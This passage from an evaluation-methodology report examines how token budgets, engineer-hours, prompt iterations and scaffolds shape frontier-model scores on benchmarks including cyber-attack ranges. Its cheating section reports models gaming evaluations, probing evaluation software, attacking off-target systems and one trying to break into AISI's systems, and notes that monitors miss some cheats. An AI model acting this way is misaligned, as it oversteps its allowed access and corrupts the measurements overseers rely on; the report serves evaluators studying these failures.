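Money gets round part of this, because prices give each kind of token a weight. According to the price list in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), a million output tokens from GPT-5.4 cost $15 and a million cached input tokens cost $0.25, so a raw total adds together things whose prices differ by a factor of 60. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) keeps fresh tokens and cached reads in separate columns for this reason. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) instead uses a weighted count for each call:

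weighted tokens = (x − x_cache) + r_c·x_cache + r_o·y

Here x is the number of input tokens, x_cache is the number of those that came from the cache, and y is the number of output tokens. The weights r_c and r_o are the prices of cached input and output relative to fresh input. They are 1/5 and 10/3 for the GLM model in that study, and 7/220 and 3 for the DeepSeek model. A run with a million input tokens, 900,000 of them cached, and 10,000 output tokens has a weighted count of about 313,000 at GLM's prices and 159,000 at DeepSeek's. The same run's count therefore differs by a factor of two because of the companies' pricing. Prices also fall over time, so a $10 limit buys more computing each year, and a dollar figure is only useful with its date and price list.

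The most practical unit is probably the total number of tokens used by the model under test, with cached input, output and other models' tokens logged separately. An analyst can use these logs to calculate the other counts and the cost at any year's prices.

### An experiment on seven benchmarks

Jessica McFadyen and four colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much token budgets matter in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published in June 2026. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's data from two cyber benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition.

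All the attempts in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold and three ways of spending more compute:

- The budget was 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. It included the tested model's input, output and reasoning but not the judge's tokens.
- When the running history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier turns.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The attempt ended early if a judge model decided that it was repeating the same answer.

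In one condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded with partial credit, the feedback was the number of points scored. The cyber benchmarks had only the condition with feedback.

To draw an effort curve, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the token count at which each attempt first reached its best score. An attempt counts as zero before that point and as its best score afterwards, and the curve is the average over all attempts. The curve can never fall, because an attempt keeps its best score even if a later answer is worse.

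McFadyen and colleagues then compared the score at the full budget with the score at the budget other evaluators typically use. TerminalBench (command-line tasks) normally has a time limit and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) has a turn limit, so they converted both to tokens. They counted the tokens their own runs had used by the point where the usual limit would have stopped them, averaged the counts for each model and took the median across models. The usual time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours became roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and the usual 50 to 250 turns became 0.47 to 16 million. Five times as many turns therefore meant about 34 times as many tokens, the kind of growth one would expect when a model rereads its history.

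The converted figures are rough because they depend on how quickly these particular models ran and how much they wrote. For Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the published limits cover only output tokens, but the paper places them on a scale of total tokens. A model that submits several answers also uses part of that total for rereading, so the starting point is probably a little too low and the gain a little too high.

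The table gives the average gain across models from the top of the typical range to the tested budget. The last column is the gain divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, so it has the same unit as γ.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested budget | Gain in points, with spread | Points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
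| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16K | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for higher scores beyond typical budgets. The last column supports this for SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench is different, because its budget rose by only 37% and its gain per tenfold rise is close to FrontierMath's. That figure is imprecise because the budget range is so short, and one spread in either direction gives a range of 2 to 16 points.

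The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so a single γ would fit some models badly. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so its gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half tasks.

### How a 25% gain fits with a gain of 0.3 points

AISI's mid-2026 post *More compute, more capability* gives a very different impression of the same research. It reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

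The results are compatible because they cover different parts of the curve. The 25% gain starts near the bottom of the range that evaluators already use, while the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points start at the top. A team that already runs SWE-Bench Pro with 250 turns gets nearly all of the improvement without the experiment's extra budget.

The TerminalBench scores are fairly consistent with a straight line against the logarithm of tokens. The average score at 10 million tokens was about 66%. If the 25% gain is relative, the score at 1 million was about 53%, so the tenfold increase in tokens added 13 points. A straight line would put 1.8 of those points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, and the measured gain there was 1.3. On SWE-Bench Pro, a similar slope would give a gain of about 3.6 points between 16 and 30 million tokens, but the measured gain was 0.3, so that curve does flatten.

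An analyst who converts scores to a reference effort therefore needs a γ for the relevant part of the curve. Using the average slope between 1 and 10 million tokens would overcorrect a SWE-Bench Pro score obtained with 30 million tokens.

### The slope at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues use a formula to check whether a curve is still rising when the budget runs out:

g_cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

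The result is in points per tenfold rise in tokens, so it estimates γ locally, at the top of the tested range. They call the remaining growth weak if g_cap is below 1, meaning the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

By this measure, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and for all ten models on the AISI capture-the-flag puzzles at 50 million. HealthBench scores had flattened for every model within the benchmark's typical 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, scores flattened early for the two oldest models, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, scores flattened for five of the six models between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

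On small benchmarks, one or two late successes can push the slope (g_cap) above the threshold of 1. FrontierMath has 12 tasks and 60 attempts for each model and condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, two late successes in 500 attempts are enough to exceed the threshold. A slope above 1 may therefore be due to luck, and a slope below 1 on FrontierMath means only that no attempt succeeded in the second half of the budget. The formula is more useful with a confidence interval, and harm modellers should not treat the threshold as a test of whether a model has been fully elicited.

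### Why newer models gain more from the same tokens

Allowing for effort would be easy if newer models differed from older ones only in needing fewer tokens for the same work. METR points out that each new curve would then be the old one shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale, and a single efficiency factor would capture the improvement. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting progress between model generations into three parts: reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts; efficiency, the number of output tokens it needs for the tasks it can reach; and reliability, how often it solves those tasks.

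Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a model could reach a task of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag puzzles and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency was less consistent. The newest models needed about a quarter of the output tokens on the capture-the-flag puzzles and two-thirds on TerminalBench, but token use did not change significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also reach harder tasks, which may take more tokens, so the researchers repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could reach. The reduction on the capture-the-flag puzzles was then about 60% instead of 75%.

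New models therefore tend to score higher at a given compute budget and start solving tasks at smaller budgets. On the capture-the-flag puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models also gained more points per tenfold rise in inference compute once they had begun to solve tasks. On those benchmarks, a γ measured on last year's models would be too small for this year's, and using it to convert a new model's high-budget score down to the reference effort would overestimate the model's ability.

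### One long attempt or several short ones

Evaluators can use a token budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 0.417 to 0.606. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 0.625 to 0.653, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. The benefit of splitting the budget was generally smaller for newer models.

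A few sessions may work better than one long session or many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents with 100 million tokens for a packing puzzle did best with three sessions. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, they scored 264 points higher than with one long session and 355 higher than with ten short ones. All three arrangements would have the same value in an effort column that records only total tokens, so the record also needs the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

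### Cyber tasks at larger budgets

AISI has tested inference compute as a unit of effort most extensively in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a joint study with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organization ran part of its private test suite on models released before and during November 2025, with limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more than older ones. AISI warns that the samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

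These token budgets are large but not expensive. An average run under the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The evaluators' main expense is repeating many tasks several times, which an attacker with one target would not have to do.

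Irregular proposes cost per success, the cost of all attempts including failures divided by the number of successes, as a guide to how large a budget should be. For example, if attempts succeeded 2% of the time with a $1 budget, 20% with $4 and 25% with $10, and each attempt used its whole budget, the cost per success would be $50, $20 and $40. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls at first because very short attempts almost never succeed, then rises because the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this dip in their data on difficult challenges.

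The lowest point of the curve is a sensible budget for someone who has many targets and wants the cheapest successes, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. In the example, stopping at $4 would miss a fifth of the successes that a $10 budget achieves, and an attacker who cared about one valuable target would pay the other $6. That budget also changes whenever prices do, even if the model stays the same.

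Inference compute has larger effects on longer tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau and no technical skill required from the operator. Better models also got further on the same budget. On a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best run completed 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

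Budgets also affect estimates of time horizons. AISI's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating this horizon, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. It keeps the limit because, without it, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

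In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimates time horizons at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The direction of the effect is more certain, because AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly in line with the time a human would need, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

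A low fixed inference budget gives comparable numbers for every model, but it also hides part of the difference between old and new models. This is awkward for a benchmark-to-harm model that uses time horizons as its ability score, because its harm regression relies on that difference.

### What equal token counts can hide

Tokens are the easiest measure of effort to collect, because software logs them during the run. One long run also gives a score at every smaller token budget, and evaluators in different countries can set the same limit.

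That last shortcut assumes that an agent plans the same way whatever its token limit. METR notes that an agent may plan differently if it knows its limit, just as a person would plan a week's work differently from a day's. The score at 1 million tokens within a 10-million-token run may therefore be lower than the score of an agent that knew it had only 1 million. METR says it's unclear how large this effect is. Evaluators could find out by running a few tasks with each limit, 1 million and 10 million tokens.

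Models can also do very different amounts of useful work with the same number of tokens. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), where agents design the physical layout of analogue circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Some of that gap is a difference in ability, which a harm model should preserve, and some may be a difference in γ, which only separate effort curves for each model can show. Even within one series of models, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

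Feedback is harder to account for, because it can change the result a great deal while adding almost nothing to the token count. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. Feedback had a smaller but significant benefit on SWE-Bench Pro, and no significant benefit on the other three benchmarks.

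Whether the result with feedback is relevant depends on what a real attacker can check. An attacker who tries a software exploit often finds out within seconds whether it worked. A novice who asks a model for a DNA sequence doesn't find out until the laboratory work is done, and even then a failure may have a cause other than the sequence. McFadyen and colleagues similarly consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code. Even in cybersecurity, tests may make feedback too easy to get. AISI's ranges are undefended, so a failed attempt uses only tokens, while a failed attempt on a monitored network could alert its defenders.

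The condition without feedback is also generous, because it counts a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. A user would have to know which answer to believe. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. For threats where the user cannot check the answers, the last answer's score is probably the better input to a harm model.

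Finally, token counts do not measure the human ingenuity that goes into designing the tools, writing the prompts and working out how the agent should summarise its history. Two teams can both report using 10 million tokens even if one spent a month on this work and the other an afternoon. In the March study, AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Tokens measure the part of elicitation that anyone can buy once the scaffold exists. They work well as the effort term when the scaffold, feedback and submission rules are constant, but a harm model that combines studies with different rules needs extra columns to record those differences.

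### Cheating as a source of false gains

A larger budget gives an agent more chances both to solve a task properly and to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Every model tested for cheating attempted it in some of the cyber evaluations. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer. An automated monitor detected these attempts, but it can miss some, so AISI treats the counts as lower bounds.

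AISI breaks these attempts down by model and by type but not by token budget, so the data can't be used to tell whether larger budgets inflate scores. They might, because longer runs give an agent more chances to try a shortcut. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying one at each turn, independently of the other turns, it would try at least one in about 10% of 100-turn runs and 63% of 1,000-turn runs. Real agents won't follow such a simple rule, but late in a long run, an agent is mostly working on tasks it has failed to solve honestly, which may make shortcuts more likely. In AISI's most striking case, a task was impossible to solve because it had been accidentally misconfigured, and the model persisted to the point of running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

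An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI staff review transcripts by hand for all published capability evaluations, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has affected the results. The late successes in the March study are therefore probably genuine, although this depends on the reviewers having caught every successful cheat.

Other results show how large the error could be. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the affected attempts and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, whereas AISI found a sevenfold rise at the cyber frontier when it raised the budget from 2.5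 million to 50 million tokens.

Evaluators who fit effort curves can limit this problem by reviewing the latest successes first. These are usually few and determine the slope at the cap, so even one or two undetected shortcuts could make a flat curve seem to be still rising.

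## Can engineer-hours and prompt iterations serve as the unit?

Token counts leave out the work of writing prompts and building the scaffold. Engineer-hours and prompt iterations could cover that work. An engineer-hour is one hour that one person spends on elicitation. A prompt iteration is one version of a prompt that a team runs and scores, and the count can also include versions of the scaffold. Both units need counting rules, and different rules can give very different totals for the same work.

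A team that measures effort in hours has to decide whose time to include. Besides the engineers, a virologist or security specialist may advise on the prompts, and other staff may read transcripts to find out why the model failed. A team that counts only its engineers will report fewer hours for the same work than one that counts everybody.

Reused scaffolds can make a larger difference. Suppose a team builds a scaffold in 400 hours, then spends 10 hours adapting it to each of 20 models. It could record 10 hours per model, 30 if it divides the building time among the models, or 410 if it counts all the work behind each result. For a benchmark-to-harm model, 410 is probably the right figure, because the twentieth model benefits from the original 400 hours as much as the first did. If γ is 15 points per tenfold rise in effort, as in the earlier example, recording 10 hours instead of 410 would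 shift the adjusted score by about 24 points.

Hours also differ in quality, since someone who has built hacking agents for years should get more done in an hour than a beginner. Weighting hours by wage would only partly correct for this, because wages also depend on the country and the employer. It may be simpler to record hours separately for experienced and inexperienced staff.

Prompt iterations are hard to count because it is unclear how much a prompt must change to become a different one. Correcting a typo and rewriting the whole prompt could each count as one iteration. The safest rule is to count every version the team scored, however small the change, because each score is another chance to pick a lucky result.

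### Hours in a hacking competition

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports figures on hours, which are rare. Petrov and Volkov, of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, wanted to know whether outside teams competing for prizes could draw out abilities that a single in-house team would miss. They had reason to suspect so, because other researchers had raised GPT-4o's success rate on one set of hacking puzzles from a published figure of at most 40% to 92% in five weeks of elicitation.

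In March 2025 Palisade and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, set 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does). The event lasted 48 hours and had a $7,500 prize pool. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one puzzle, including six AI teams that ran seven agents between them. A few days later, some of the agents also entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger competition with 62 puzzles.

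| Agent | Reported preparation | Solved in the first event (of 20) | Solved in Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours on a custom scaffold | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds and prompts | 19 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Off-the-shelf coding agent with a hacking prompt | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Scaffold from an earlier study, no hours given | 14 | 2 |

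CAI's developers spent about 29 times as many hours as Imperturbable's, but the two agents solved the same number of puzzles in the first event. The extra hours may still have improved CAI, because the puzzles were too easy to separate the best agents, four of which solved 19. Imperturbable's 17 hours also exclude the work other people had put into the two scaffolds it adapted, EnIGMA and Claude Code.

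In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved four times as many puzzles as Palisade's Claude Code agent. But about two-thirds of the puzzles required the agent to interact with outside machines, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. Much of the gap may therefore come from one missing feature, which an engineer might have added in far less than 500 hours. An effort term that rises smoothly with the logarithm of hours would fit such a sudden gain poorly.

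Prize money is an even worse measure of effort here. At an assumed $100 an hour, CAI's preparation alone would have cost $50,000, more than six times the $7,500 that Palisade paid in prizes. Most of the effort was unpaid. None of the nine security start-ups that Palisade invited took part, while CAI's team and several individuals volunteered without an invitation.

Participants can misremember their hours, but software can log the work as it happens. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour student competition in which the organisers recorded every prompt and response. A log like that provides an iteration count for both anchor-study participants and evaluators.

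### The expected best of n prompts

Iterations are easier than hours to treat mathematically. Suppose a team tries n prompts whose scores are independent draws from the same distribution. If F(x) is the probability that one prompt scores at most x, the probability that all n do is F(x)ⁿ. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives the expected best score from this:

expected best of n = ∫ x·n·f(x)·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

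Here f(x) is the probability density of a single score. For a normal distribution, the expected best score is the mean plus the standard deviation times a number that depends only on n. That number is about 1.54 for 10 prompts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected best is 6.2 points above the mean for 10 prompts, 10.0 for 100 and 13.0 for 1,000.

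The gain per tenfold rise in iterations therefore falls from 6.2 points to just under 4 and then to about 3, so a constant γ is only an approximation. The iteration count also means little without the standard deviation. If a model responds to all prompts in nearly the same way, with a standard deviation of 1 point, trying 100 prompts gains only 2.5 points.

The team would get these gains only if it knew each prompt's true score, but a benchmark gives an estimate. Suppose each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly what a test of 100 questions gives for a score near 50. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 5²) = 6.4, and the best of 100 prompts appears to be 16.1 points above the mean. True scores account for only 16/41 of the variance, so on average the chosen prompt is really 6.3 points above the mean, and the other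 9.8 points come from measurement error. With 10 prompts, the apparent gain is 9.9 points and the real one is 3.8.

In practice the prompts are scored on the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated. This makes the overstatement smaller than it would be with independent errors, but it still grows with the number of prompts. According to *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), there is in general no unbiased estimator for the value of the best of several noisy options. A team can avoid the overstatement for its chosen prompt by scoring that prompt again on new questions.

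The real gain can also disappear when the new tasks are of a different kind. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automated search in which a coding agent proposes new scaffolds after reading the code, scores and transcripts of earlier ones. The search found scaffolds that beat hand-built ones on TerminalBench-2, but Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TransHarness* that it used the same tasks as the final test. When they ran the search on a separate set of coding tasks, the score improved on that set but fell by 4.1 points on a new benchmark, DeepSWE. The new scaffold gained 12.7 points there on tasks that had previously failed, but lost 16.8 points on tasks that had previously succeeded.

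### "Show Your Work" and its critics

Machine learning researchers had a similar problem before prompts mattered much. A model's score depended on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, and a team with more computing power could try more of them. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed that papers report how the expected best score changes with the number of settings tried, as well as the best score found.

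Their method needs no extra training runs. Suppose a team has tried B settings at random and sorted the scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. The estimated best of n, for any n up to B, is:

Σ vᵢ·[(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

This is the average best score from repeatedly drawing n of the B results with replacement. On a text classification task with 50 trials per model, logistic regression did better than a neural network for budgets under 10 trials and worse for larger ones. Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning published scores would have required, including one unreported budget of about 18 days on a graphics processor. They made no claim about budgets larger than B.

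Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average. Each result goes back before the next draw, so all n draws can miss the best result. With 25 trials and n = 25, this happens about 36% of the time. In one simulation, the bias reversed the ranking of two models. The 95% confidence intervals they built by resampling the data contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. They proposed an unbiased estimate that draws without replacement.

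The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). In their simulations, the unbiased estimate varied more from sample to sample, and the original estimate had the smallest average squared error. When they compared two real models, using the original estimate also led to the wrong choice less often. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, showed that the choice of estimate mattered less than the amount of data, since different samples of 25 trials gave contradictory answers with either estimate. They derived confidence bands that contain the whole curve with a stated probability.

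Later work predicted results beyond the tested budget. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, fitted a formula to the best results from 48 random trials and compared its predictions with results from 1,024 trials. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) builds on that formula. The formula assumes that scores vary smoothly around the best settings, which is plausible for a learning rate but much less so for the wording of a prompt.

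### Iterations that learn from earlier ones

All of these methods rely on independent random trials. Dodge and colleagues describe manual search as adaptive, because people choose each new setting after seeing earlier results. They also describe it as the least reproducible kind of search, because different people make different choices. Prompt engineers also search this way.

Adaptive search can gain more or less than the formula predicts. An engineer who reads the transcripts may find a broken tool and gain 20 points by fixing it. Another may make 100 small edits to the same prompt and get versions that score alike. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the expected best of 100 is 5.0 points above the mean instead of 10.0. The order of the trials also matters, so shuffling them cannot give an estimate of the score a smaller budget would have produced. That estimate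 would require repeating the whole search, preferably with different engineers.

Automated optimisation makes iterations easier to repeat, but it doesn't make them comparable. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, had a language model rewrite the descriptions that an AI assistant uses to choose among its tools. At each iteration, the model received up to five examples of each kind of error. On a library of about 16,000 tools, accuracy (measured by F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken choices) rose by 4.24 points with a limit of 5 iterations, 4.65 with 10 and 5.07 with 30. A single rewrite based on all the errors at once raised it by 4.45 points, more than the run with a limit of 5 iterations.

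Iterations can also contain different numbers of prompts. The procedure in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) stops after three iterations, each of which generates and scores several variants. The best-of-n formula would need the number of variants. Iterations also differ in how many tokens they use. According to *HERO* (2026), an optimiser called ACE used 20,800 to 38,500 tokens per call, while another, MIPROv2, used 7,500 on a coding benchmark where its token use was unusually high.

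Tuning can lower a score before raising it. Xia and colleagues tuned a scaffold with a method that learns from successful and failed attempts at the same task, and varied the number of tasks it learned from. On DeepSWE, the tuned scaffold scored 3.2 points lower than the original after 25 tasks and 2.4 lower after 50, but 1.2 higher after 75 and 3.2 higher after 100. A team that stopped after 25 or 50 tasks would have lowered its score by tuning, which no positive γ can represent.

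### What an engineer-hour contains in 2026

Automation changes hours even more than it changes iterations. Zhou and colleagues timed a Microsoft scientist who took 120 minutes to tune one description by hand. Their automated procedure took 3.8 minutes, and across nine descriptions it matched manual tuning, with average F1 scores of 79.2 and 79.4. If evaluators recorded those times as effort and used a γ of 15, two equally good results would get adjusted scores about 22 points apart. The timing covers only one description, so the ratio between the two times is rough.

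Fully automated prompt writing was still unusual a year ago. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 deployed agents and found that 34% used prompts written by hand, 45% used prompts that people had drafted with a language model's help, and only 9% used automated optimisers. Counting hours is a problem for the 45% group because the record includes the person's time but omits the model's.

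Figures from OpenAI suggest how large the missing part can be. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. A November 2026 update with the same main title gives the October spending in the table below. The September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The last column assumes an eight-hour day and an invented wage of $150 an hour.

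| 2026 | Median researcher's AI use per day | 90th percentile per day | Median cost of one engineer-hour, including wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 | About $225 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | About $340 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | $450 |

On these assumptions, the cost of the resources in an hour of work doubled in about two months. In October, the AI used in an engineer-hour cost nearly ten times as much at the 90th percentile as at the median. These figures cover all kinds of research, not just elicitation. They are also based on list prices, and OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. People still do much of the work closest to elicitation. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at only 29% of tasks that involved building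 environments for training and evaluating models.

### Is total cost a better unit?

Total cost puts human and machine labour on one scale:

total cost = hours × hourly wage + tokens × price per token + other payments

This is better than engineer-hours for comparing a team that writes its prompts by hand with one that uses agents. It also replaces three numbers (hours, tokens and iterations) with one, which matters when only a few anchor studies are available to fit the model.

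Token prices can fall quickly, which affects total cost just as it affects cost limits on inference. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (2026) cites an index in which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June to $0.99 on 5 September, so the same budget bought more than twice as many tokens. Evaluators can correct for this by pricing all the work at one date's wages and token prices, but only if they recorded the hours and token counts.

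Fixed prices don't correct for better methods. Two hours of the Microsoft scientist's time at $150 an hour would cost $300, and the automated procedure should get the same result for far less. The total also excludes tools that the team got free, such as the scaffolds that Imperturbable adapted.

Another problem is that the total cost depends partly on the size of the benchmark, because a team pays for development once but for inference on every attempt. Suppose a scaffold costs $50,000 to develop and $10 per attempt to run. With five attempts per task, a benchmark of 40 tasks would cost $52,000 and one of 1,000 tasks would cost $100,000, even though the evaluators worked equally hard on each task.

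Development and inference can also substitute for each other. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to improve a model's scaffold on a legal benchmark. The new scaffold raised the score by 25 points when the model had one attempt per task, but by only 3 when it had 64 attempts and needed to succeed once. The value of development work therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluators allow, which a single total for effort doesn't show.

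If a harm model can include only one measure of development effort, total cost is the better choice. It should be calculated at stated wages and prices, include the tokens that agents use during development, and exclude the cost of running the final benchmark. Inference compute per attempt then needs its own column.

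## Can scaffolds and other enhancements be placed on a common scale?

Hours and dollars measure the work behind a scaffold (or "harness", as many papers call it). An evaluator could grade the finished scaffold instead, on the assumption that a more sophisticated one gets more out of a model. Sophistication usually means some mix of four features:

- tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser
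- memory, including summaries that replace old history when it grows too long
- planning, such as a to-do list that the model sees at every turn
- selection, where the model proposes several actions and the scaffold keeps the best one.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer division into six functions, which also covers recovering from errors and enforcing permissions and budgets.

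A list of features can at best rank scaffolds. It places a scaffold with all four features above one that has only tools, but it doesn't show by how much. Four features that are each present or absent allow 16 scaffolds, which form 120 pairs. The list can't rank 55 of those pairs, because each scaffold has a feature the other lacks. Counting features would make these pairs comparable, but it assumes that planning is worth as much as memory for every model and task.

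Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give good reason to doubt that assumption. They built a scaffold for medical tasks and switched off one feature at a time. On browser tasks, such as resolving an insurance denial, removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 18 points and left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's unchanged. Removing the summaries of its history lowered the Qwen model's success rate on the same tasks by 39 points, because the history usually overflowed the input limit, which Wang and colleagues had deliberately set low. Removing them made almost no difference to clinical calculations. In ordinary scaffolds with the models' full limits, summarising happened in only 2–5% of runs, so a scaffold can have a listed feature that it rarely uses.

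### METR's four scaffolds

METR tried out a ranking of this kind in an experiment it published in March 2024, using models that are now long out of date. It built four scaffolds of rising complexity:

1. A basic scaffold had a short prompt and could run command-line and Python code.
2. The next used OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calls.
3. The third added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images.
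4. The last had the same tools, but the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

METR tested GPT-4 in four scaffolds on 195 tasks, ranging from system administration to general-knowledge questions. In the basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. That gain came from OpenAI's post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. METR's improvements to the scaffold then raised the rate to 38%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Coding the four scaffolds as 1 to 4 would treat each step as a gain of about 2.7 percentage points, but the results don't establish that the steps are equal, or even that each one helps.

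A more complex scaffold can also perform worse. METR ran the same model in two well-known open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, and both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold. AutoGPT broke its goal into sub-tasks, put them in order and stored them in memory, so a count of features would have ranked it above the basic scaffold.

METR also reported spending only "a day or two" on better prompts for the raw model, and thought that more work would probably have raised the 5%. Some of the gain credited to OpenAI's post-training may therefore reflect METR's limited effort to prompt the raw model.

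### Low and high elicitation

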